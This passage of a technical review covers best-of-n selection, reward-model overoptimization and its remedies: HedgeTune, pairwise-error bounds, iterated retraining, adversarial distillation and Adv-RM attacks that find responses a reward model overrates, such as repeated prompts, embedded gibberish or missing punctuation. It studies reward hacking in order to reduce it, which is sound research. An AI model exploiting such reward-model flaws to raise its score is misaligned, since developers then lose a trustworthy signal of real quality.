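They conclude that best-of-Poisson can stand in for RLHF training at any penalty strength. The calculation supports this only when the target tilts by reward quantile, whereas KL-penalised RLHF tilts by raw score. A response with an extreme raw score can get a weight of many thousands in the RLHF target, but at most μ + 1 under best-of-Poisson. Ordinary best-of-n is also close to the quantile tilt. Best-of-3 has a KL divergence of 0.43 nats from the base model, compared with 0.41 for the ideal tilt with the same average quantile. The main practical advantage of best-of-Poisson is that μ can be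 any positive number, while n must be a whole number.

### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues find the threshold with an algorithm called HedgeTune. At a turning point the derivative of R is zero, which for best-of-n means

∫ r(u)·(1 + n ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below the quantile e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so raising n moves probability from responses below that quantile to those above it. At n = 12, the quantile is the 92nd percentile. At the threshold value of n, the true reward gained above the quantile equals the true reward lost below it.

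1. Draw a set of responses and score each with both the critic and the true reward.
2. Replace the critic's scores with their quantiles.
3. Estimate the integral for a trial value of n.
4. Adjust n by a standard root-finding method until the estimate is zero, and round to the nearest whole number.

For best-of-Poisson, HedgeTune solves a similar equation for μ. For soft best-of-n, it simulates batches of n draws and searches for the λ at which the covariance between true reward and quantile within a batch averages zero. Khalaf and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't guarantee a threshold in this case and that simple estimates can be numerically unstable.

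Step 1 takes the most work because the developer needs true rewards for a sample of responses, but it only has to be done once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these rewards from a language model acting as judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every request. The resulting threshold is based on that judge's scores, so it will be too high if the judge makes some of the same mistakes as the critic.

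The derivative is also zero at a minimum, so a developer should compare the result with n = 1 and with the largest n the budget allows. Once each response in a pool has both a critic score and a true reward, the counting formula that Nakano and colleagues used for WebGPT gives the average true reward for every n up to the size of the pool. This shows the whole curve over that range, even if it has more than one turning point.

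### Tests with Pythia models

In the first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a small open language model from the Pythia series. They used another Pythia model's scores as the true reward. For the proxy, they kept these scores but reversed the order of the top responses, with the reversed group ranging in size from 5% to 20%. They then measured how often the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10% in true reward.

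Best-of-n and best-of-Poisson both improved and then declined, and HedgeTune found the peaks. Even when only the top 5% was reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did about 10% better than best-of-n from n ≈ 50 on. The researchers built the decline into the proxy, so this experiment tests the tuning method, not how common hacking is.

The second experiment used proxy reward models whose errors came from training. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had produced 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference labels from AlpacaRM. One group of proxies had clean labels and the other had 25% of its labels randomised, with four random seeds for each setting. They then compared the selection rules on 800 prompts.

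Hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and with fewer training examples. In some runs true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was no selection. In a few runs it fell or stayed flat, then rose at large n. Every pattern that includes a decline therefore occurred with trained critics, which is a reason to measure the curve before choosing n. Where hacking occurred, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ could match the peak of best-of-n and then stay almost level as n grew, so it reduced the harm from a large n but did not reach a higher peak.

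### Win rate and pairwise error

Tuning n also matters for the claim that best-of-n is suboptimal. Sriraman and Block argue that this conclusion follows from how Huang and colleagues measured critic error and output quality.

Multiplying every score by ten greatly changes the mean squared error that Huang and colleagues used, but it doesn't change which response best-of-n returns. Squared error also assumes that a numerical true reward exists. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, and Sriraman and Block doubt that comparisons define more than a ranking. They instead use the pairwise error ε_pw, which is roughly the probability that the critic and the true reward rank two random responses differently. If the responses are tied under only one of these rankings, that counts as half a disagreement.

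They replace average reward with win rate, the probability that the selected response is truly better than a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting as half. Many evaluations of open-ended text already use win rate. Regret is the win rate of an ideal comparator minus that of the selection rule.

Their bound for best-of-n has the same structure as the earlier one. For any M, the regret is at most a constant times

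(M + N)·ε_pw + E_M + e^(−N/M),

where N is the number of candidates and E_M is, as before, the part of the comparator's probability that a cap of M on the density ratio cuts off. For a given M, the first term grows with N and the last one shrinks. E_M depends only on M, and a looser cap makes it smaller. They also prove that, for any selection rule, some case has a regret of at least about M·ε_pw + E_M at the best M. With a well-chosen N, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of that limit, so no other rule can do much better in the worst case.

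For example, if a comparator returns only the best tenth of responses, E_M is zero at M = 10. With ε_pw = 0.002 and constants of 1, the bound is smallest near N = 40, at about 0.12, and passes 1 before N = 500. The limit for every rule is 0.02.

These guarantees require an accurate critic. The reward model that Liu and colleagues trained disagreed with people on 27% of held-out pairs of summaries. Even if only a third of those disagreements were the model's errors, ε_pw would be about 0.09, and the bound in this example would exceed 1 for every N. The theorem explains why tuned best-of-n can be hard to beat, but it doesn't show that best-of-n is reliable with a typical reward model.

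### Why large N still fails

Best-of-n can make a response N times as likely, so it can also multiply the critic's rate of wrong comparisons by about N. Suppose again that one response in 1,000 is bad and that the critic ranks it above all the others but ranks the rest correctly. If the bad response is truly the worst, the critic is wrong about nearly every pair that contains exactly one bad response, and ε_pw is 0.002. The true win rate of best-of-n rises from 0.50 without selection to 0.94 at N = 31, then falls to 0.37 at N = 1,000, so overoptimization still occurs after changing the measure of quality.

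Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant with a separate limit M on selection pressure.

1. Draw N responses and rank them by the critic's score.
2. Keep the top N/M of them, rounded up.
3. Return one of these at random.

With N = 1,000 and M = 20, for example, the rule picks at random from the top 50 responses. When N is no larger than M, the rule is ordinary best-of-n. As N grows, the output approaches the base distribution restricted to the critic's top 1/M of responses, where each response is at most M times as likely as it was in the base distribution. In the example with the bad response, the win rate settles near 0.95 when M = 31.

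The rule comes from maximising the average critic score minus R_max·E_M(π ‖ π_ref), where the penalty applies only to density ratios above M. Raising a response's ratio up to M costs nothing, and raising it further costs at least as much as any score could repay. The best policy therefore gives a ratio of M to the highest-scoring responses until it has used up all the probability. For this rule, the bound on regret is a constant times

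E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/N,

which never grows with N. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual method when a large N isn't a concern.

In the limit, the variant applies a hard threshold to the critic's score. Neither win rate nor average reward measures the variety that the threshold removes. The threshold may suit a developer who needs one good answer, but it is a poor choice when the selected outputs should be as varied as the original distribution.

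### What divides the two analyses

| | Average reward (2025) | Win rate (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's error | mean squared difference in scores | rate of wrong pairwise comparisons |
| Best-of-n with a well-chosen n | suboptimal in the worst case, near-optimal for right-or-wrong answers | optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with a very large n | can overoptimize | can overoptimize |
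| Proposed alternative | weights that rise linearly above a threshold | equal weights for the critic's top 1/M |

A critic can have a low pairwise error and a high squared error, or the reverse. A critic that multiplies all true rewards by ten has no pairwise error but a large squared error. If many responses differ in quality by only a thousandth of a point, errors of a hundredth keep the squared error tiny but put many pairs in the wrong order.

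The choice of quality measure matters most for rare disasters. The hardest cases for average reward are those where a few improbable responses carry a large difference in value. These cases hardly affect win rate, because it counts a narrow loss and a catastrophic failure equally. The developer of a writing assistant may only need to know how often people prefer the selected draft. But if one answer in a hundred could injure someone, average reward is the better measure, provided the developer can quantify the harm.

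Much of the disagreement disappears when answers are either right or wrong. Average reward and win rate then agree up to a constant factor, and well-tuned best-of-n is near-optimal in both analyses. When quality is graded, each proposed remedy can fail by the other's standard. Sriraman and Block construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism, even with its best setting, has many times the win-rate regret of their own variant. They also prove that a small pairwise error can't guarantee a high average reward.

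Their main results measure win rate against the base model, while common benchmarks compare responses with those of a stronger model. The guarantees still hold for that comparison, but the error term grows by a factor L, the largest density ratio of the stronger model to the base model. L could be very large if the stronger model often writes answers that the base model almost never produces.

According to both papers, n must not be too large. A developer's options for dealing with this depend on whether true rewards are available for tuning.

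### Experiments in 2026

Hsu, Lei and Chen (*Best-of-Tails*, 2026) compared the selection rules on the same school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions that Huang and colleagues had used. They tested three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and the same four critics, with up to 1,024 candidates per question. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved results at first, then made them worse by overoptimizing the critic's score. InferenceTimePessimism avoided this decline but stopped improving early. The same pattern appeared on open-ended requests, where a reward model's score served as the true reward.

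Soft best-of-n stayed almost level in Khalaf and colleagues' experiments. The difference probably comes from λ, which they tuned against true rewards. A soft rule with a badly chosen λ can still overoptimize.

Hsu and colleagues propose to adjust the rule for each prompt. Their weight is

[1 + (α − 1)·r/λ]^(1/(α−1)),

with critic scores r between 0 and 1, and with λ here dividing the score, so that a smaller λ means stronger selection. As α approaches 1 this becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-n, and at α = 2 it is a straight line, as in InferenceTimePessimism. The method estimates from the highest scores how densely responses crowd near the maximum, and uses a larger, more cautious α where they crowd together. In the experiments it reached higher true rewards than InferenceTimePessimism without the later decline. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than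 50 candidates. It also uses only the critic's scores, so it can't distinguish a prompt with many excellent answers from one where the critic overrates many poor ones.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes adjusting the base model's temperature and combining several reward models, with weights calibrated to reduce reward hacking.

In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep ordinary best-of-n but tune it with fewer true rewards. They object that HedgeTune needs a true reward for every sampled candidate and gives no measure of uncertainty. Their method needs only one response with a known true reward per prompt, such as a recorded answer with the user's feedback. It samples more responses to the same prompt and ranks the recorded response among them by critic score. If that response ranks at quantile F, best-of-n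 would return it about n·F^(n−1) times as often as the base model does.

The estimate for each n starts from a model's predictions of true reward for the responses that best-of-n would select. It then adds the prediction's error on the recorded response, multiplied by that weight. The correction keeps the estimate accurate on average even when the predictions are poor. In a simulation with n = 256, the predictions alone were off by 0.369, while the corrected estimate was off by 0.003.

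Precision still falls as n grows, because a few top-ranked responses receive very large weights. In the same simulation, the 95% confidence interval was 0.052 wide at n = 8 and 0.455 wide at n = 256. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore compute a lower confidence limit for each n's improvement over no selection, and choose the n with the highest limit. If no limit is above zero, they don't select at all. The developer sets in advance the probability that, with enough data, selection at the chosen n will perform at least as well as the base model.

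The test used 1,319 GSM8K problems with 512 stored responses each. With the small OASST reward model as critic, the critic's score kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell. On Qwen3.5-4B, the strongest of the three language models discussed for this risk, always using n = 256 often gave lower accuracy than no selection. Choosing the n with the highest estimated accuracy did better, and the cautious rule made even fewer harmful choices.

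## Critics retrained against the outputs they judge, 2022 to 2026

The selection rules so far leave the critic fixed, but a developer can also retrain it. Discriminators seem to have an advantage here because a GAN's discriminator trains against its own generator's latest images, whereas developers usually fit a reward model once, to a fixed set of labelled pairs.

Training a critic on the generator's own outputs helps less than it seems to, because the critic stays fixed during selection, and selection favours outputs that were rare in its training data. Azadi and colleagues fitted the last layer of their ImageNet discriminator on 10,000 generated images. At a 14% acceptance rate, about 1,400 of those would have passed, so the discriminator had trained on many images like the ones it later accepted. Under best-of-1,000, the selected images would come from roughly the top thousandth of its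 ranking, which held about ten of its training images. The proxy reward models of Gao and colleagues had also trained on responses from the model whose outputs they later ranked, and true reward still fell. WebGPT's reward model was a partial exception, since its training comparisons included answers chosen by best-of-n.

The obvious remedy is to label the selected outputs and retrain the critic on them. For a discriminator, this changes the meaning of the score. In the example of sharp and blurry images, 80% of the images DRS keeps are sharp, matching the target. A discriminator retrained on the kept images could not distinguish them from real ones and would give every image a logit of 0. It would then accept every new image from the generator, and half of them would be blurry again. The developer would have to apply it only to images the old discriminator had already accepted. A reward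 model doesn't have this problem, because people's preference between two responses doesn't depend on how often the language model writes them.

### The estimate for repeated retraining

Gao and colleagues estimated how much repeated retraining would help reinforcement learning. Their law for a single run is R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. Suppose a developer splits the run into k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, and trains a new reward model on fresh feedback before each one. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

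R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore gains β·d·log k. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, a single run peaks at a true reward of 5.0 when d is about 20. Splitting the same distance into four rounds adds 7.0. The α term doesn't change, so retraining doesn't recover the reward that selection loses to regressional noise.

The assumption that distances add up is based on the finding that √KL grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Keeping the coefficients constant assumes that each new reward model is as reliable on the current model's responses as the first one was on the original model's. The estimated gain also rises without limit as k grows, because short rounds stay near d = 0, where the formula probably fails. Gao and colleagues accept that the estimate can hold only up to some number of rounds, and they leave finding that number to future work.

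The result doesn't carry over to best-of-n, which follows a different law, d(α − βd). The same substitution gives a gain of βd²(1 − 1/k), which can never exceed βd². The assumptions also fit badly, because best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged and so gives a second round no new starting point. A developer could run best-of-10 on the winners of best-of-10, but with the same critic this is best-of-100. One round of best-of-10 has a d of about 1.18, and best-of-100 has a d of 1.90, less than the 2.37 that adding two rounds would give. With two critics whose scores were unrelated, d would be 1.67. Four such rounds would also take 10,000 draws per output.

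Retraining the critic and selecting from the original model again with the same n would be more practical. This keeps the distance d the same, so any benefit comes from better values of α and β, but the estimate assumes these never change.

### Four rounds with a gold reward model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining of the reward model. The experiments used a 410-million-parameter Pythia language model, proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of annotators. In each round, the latest language model answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy and ran PPO against it.

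Over four rounds, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed and the gold scores rose. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive by the fourth when each round of PPO restarted from the original model.

Training each proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, such a proxy has four times as many labels as in the first, so its improvement could come from newer responses, more data or both. Proxies trained only on the latest round's labels had no more data than the first proxy, yet they also improved substantially on it, which suggests that labelling the outputs that optimisation favours helps even without extra data. This variant had only four random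 seeds, while the others had eight.

Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. When PPO instead continued from the previous round's model, the damage from overoptimization carried over, and the mean gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. This casts some doubt on Gao and colleagues' estimate, which assumes that each round builds on the last, but it doesn't refute it. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for 6,000 steps, long enough to overoptimize, whereas the estimate divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds. The result is more encouraging for best-of-n, which always draws from the original model and so doesn't carry over damage from earlier rounds.

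### Discriminators trained alongside a language model

In a GAN, the critic trains continuously rather than in a few rounds. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to text. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and "black-box" means that the researchers have the teacher's text but not its token probabilities. The paper's baseline is the usual method, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's responses word for word.

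Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) treats the student model as a generator. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs a score.

1. Train the student on the teacher's responses for one pass through the data, and train the discriminator to score the teacher's response above the student's.
2. Sample several student responses to each prompt and score them with the discriminator.
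3. Update the student by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward.
4. Update the discriminator on the new student responses, each paired with the teacher's response to the same prompt.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The researchers compared GAD with a version that uses a fixed discriminator. They froze the student after the first step, trained a discriminator on its outputs for two passes, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward for training the student. After about 300 training steps, the student began to exploit the fixed discriminator by writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. With the co-trained discriminator, training remained stable throughout.

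Like the discriminator in DRS, the fixed critic in this experiment was trained on outputs from the student it later scored. This did little to keep its scores reliable once reinforcement learning moved the student away from those outputs. Co-training helps because it can correct the critic's errors. If the discriminator overrates long answers, the student writes more of them, and they are then added to the discriminator's training data, labeled as student text, alongside shorter answers from the teacher.

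The correction was incomplete. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on held-out prompts from the same source as the training prompts. GPT-4o judged the student's answers, and a score of 50 means they were on par with its own reference answers.

| Model | Score | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, the teacher | 51.7 | 329 |
| Student before distillation | 50.0 | 322 |
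| Student, imitation only | 50.6 | 319 |
| Student, GAD | 52.1 | 439 |

The GAD student scored slightly above the teacher it was meant to match, with answers a third longer. Ye and colleagues write that GAD keeps the student's original length distribution, but on these prompts its answers were 36% longer than before. They also chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its responses were an acceptable length, which would hide the worst cases. The judge may simply favour longer answers. In a separate test, human annotators compared GAD's answers with those of the original and imitation-trained students. In nearly all comparisons, they preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the other student's less than 30% of the time.

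The balance between the two networks also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method but 49.0 without the discriminator's initial training, about the same as with imitation alone (49.2). Giving a 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models were harder to exploit, but they studied fixed critics rather than retrained ones.

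#### Keeping old failures in the training data

A discriminator that trains only on the latest responses can forget. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal score for a response y is

log(τ(y)/q(y)) + c,

where τ is the teacher's distribution, q is the distribution of the student responses in the discriminator's training data, and c is a constant for each prompt. This is the log density ratio of DRS again, with the teacher's text in place of real images. Every update to the student changes q and therefore the ideal score. If the student stops inventing facts for a while, invented facts disappear from the discriminator's training data, and nothing maintains the penalty on them.

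Ma and colleagues therefore fill half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 comparisons made in recent steps. The student still trains only on its own fresh responses. In their example with two answers, A and B, the teacher gives A 80% of the time, the current student 20%, and recent students 50%. An ideal discriminator trained only on fresh responses scores A above B by log 16 ≈ 2.77. Adding the pool reduces the gap to 2.01, so a temporary shift in the student's behaviour has less effect on the reward.

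The pool raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, across two students and three judge models, with the same amount of discriminator training. In the run that Ma and colleagues examined in detail, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. Below chance, the discriminator scores the student's response above the teacher's more often than not, so its reward is a poor guide to the teacher's behaviour. The pool also adds bias, because the ideal discriminator score is no longer the density ratio for the current student. They prove that the reward estimate improves only if the pool reduces random error by more than it adds in bias.

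In their rerun, the original GAD method also showed more modest gains. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, it beat imitation by 0.1, 0.5 or 1.9 points, depending on the judge.

GAD's discriminator still identified the teacher's response 89% of the time on average during that run. It therefore had information that the student hadn't learned, and Azadi and colleagues exploited the same kind of gap in 2018. Both groups evaluated single responses from their students, so it is an open question whether this discriminator would also be useful for selecting among finished drafts.

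### Reward models trained on attacks

Reward models have no teacher's text to supply new labels. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, avoid buying labels by searching for responses so bad that nobody needs to check them. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to attack a reward model R₁ with the help of a second one, R₂. The attacker's reward is

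R₁ − λR₂,

provided that R₁ scores the response above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Responses below that threshold get a large penalty. With λ between 8 and 12, the attacker looks mainly for responses that R₂ rates as terrible and R₁ still rates as better than average.

The researchers keep the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each one with an ordinary response that scores above average and label the ordinary one as preferred. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

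The automatic labels rely on strong disagreement between the two reward models as a sign of poor quality. In a test with a gold model, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation among the attacker's responses (−0.70). The method can't find errors that both reward models share.

The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Four annotators judged 50 pairs per method and agreed that the attacker's response was worse in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter model. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to responses with gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion-parameter model to responses without punctuation.

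This shows that large reward models contain severe errors, but not that selection would find them. In the test with a gold model, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. An ordinary model that the researchers deliberately trained three times too long succeeded only about 8% of the time, and its responses were often still good apart from excessive formatting. A base model rarely writes an answer without punctuation, so best-of-n would seldom have one to choose.

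Retraining on the attacks mostly delayed reward hacking. Language models trained by reinforcement learning against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones. In the gold-model test, the best true reward rose only slightly. Adding more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the trained language models worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

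### Generators trained for selection

A developer can also train the generator to account for the selection that will follow. Verine and colleagues did this on CelebA with their budgeted acceptance rule, training the generator to minimise the distance between the real data and the samples left after rejection.

Accepting images with probability a(x), at K draws per kept image, changes the density ratio from r(x) to r(x)/(K·a(x)), so the generator's loss becomes

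E[K·a(x)·f(r(x)/(K·a(x)))],

where the average is over unselected images and f is the function that defines the chosen divergence. One discriminator, trained on real and unselected images, is enough to estimate r. Each training step updates the discriminator, adjusts the acceptance rule to the budget, and then updates the generator.

Verine and colleagues illustrate the effect with real data in two separate clusters and a generator that can only produce a single bell curve. Ordinary training places the curve over one cluster, and rejection can't restore the other. Training for rejection spreads the curve over both clusters, and the acceptance rule then removes many of the points between them.

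The table gives their results with BigGAN after rejection at two draws per kept image, with precision and recall in percent.

| Dataset | Training | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | hinge loss | 8.43 | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN loss, rejection ignored | 11.18 | 83.2 | 68.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN loss, rejection anticipated | 8.98 | 80.1 | 69.6 |
| CelebA | hinge loss | 9.33 | 80.2 | 57.8 |
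| CelebA | the same, then fine-tuned for rejection | 3.74 | 74.4 | 65.2 |
| ImageNet | hinge loss | 12.18 | 27.8 | 34.3 |
| ImageNet | the same, then fine-tuned for rejection | 11.65 | 26.8 | 46.2 |

Recall rose and precision fell on all three datasets, as expected when a generator spreads its samples more widely. On CIFAR-10, accounting for rejection during training improved FID over the same loss without it, but the ordinary hinge loss gave a better FID than either. The fine-tuning experiments on CelebA and ImageNet had no control that received the same extra training without accounting for rejection, so some of the gains may come from the extra training or the change of loss.

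Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to best-of-n. Picking the highest-scoring response is a discrete choice, so one can't differentiate through it in the usual way. They devised imitation-learning and reinforcement-learning methods that avoid this problem, and they report better best-of-n results. The trained models learned to mix their best responses with more varied ones.

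Selection by a critic can work better when drafts vary. Suppose method A solves 60% of a set of problems and method B solves the other 40%. A model that always uses A succeeds 60% of the time, however many drafts it writes. A model that picks a method at random for each draft succeeds 50% of the time with one draft, but 94% of the time with four drafts and a perfect critic. If the critic chose no better than chance, the second model would succeed only 50% of the time even with four drafts, so training for selection also makes the developer more dependent on the critic.

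*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) groups the work of Chow and colleagues with that of Sessa and colleagues. Chow and colleagues train a model whose outputs will still go through selection when it is used, while Sessa and colleagues train theirs to do without that step.

### The price of new labels

Labeling data for a discriminator takes almost no work after the first collection. Ye and colleagues gathered about 200,000 teacher responses once, and every later student response was already labeled because they knew which model had written it. Preference labels, by contrast, require a judge for every new comparison. Stiennon and colleagues collected nearly 65,000 comparisons for Reddit summaries alone, and Wolf and colleagues were able to run four rounds partly because a gold model provided the judgments.

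Best-of-n can at least make each label a developer buys more useful. Of the responses that Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on, only about 180 would rank in the top thousandth for their prompts. A developer who runs best-of-1,000 on 1,000 prompts, and pays for one comparison of each winner with an ordinary draft, gets about 1,000 such responses. Wolf and colleagues' results with proxies trained only on the latest round suggest that labeling these responses would help, although those results come from reinforcement learning.

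Labels that record only whether the teacher or the student wrote an answer also train the critic to judge resemblance to the teacher instead of quality. Suppose the teacher answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time and the student has reached 80%. If correctness is the only difference between their answers, the ideal discriminator gives correct answers a score of log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 and wrong ones log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69. It would reward the student for making more mistakes until the student's accuracy fell to 60%. A reward model trained on people's choices would favour the correct answers if the annotators could recognise them.
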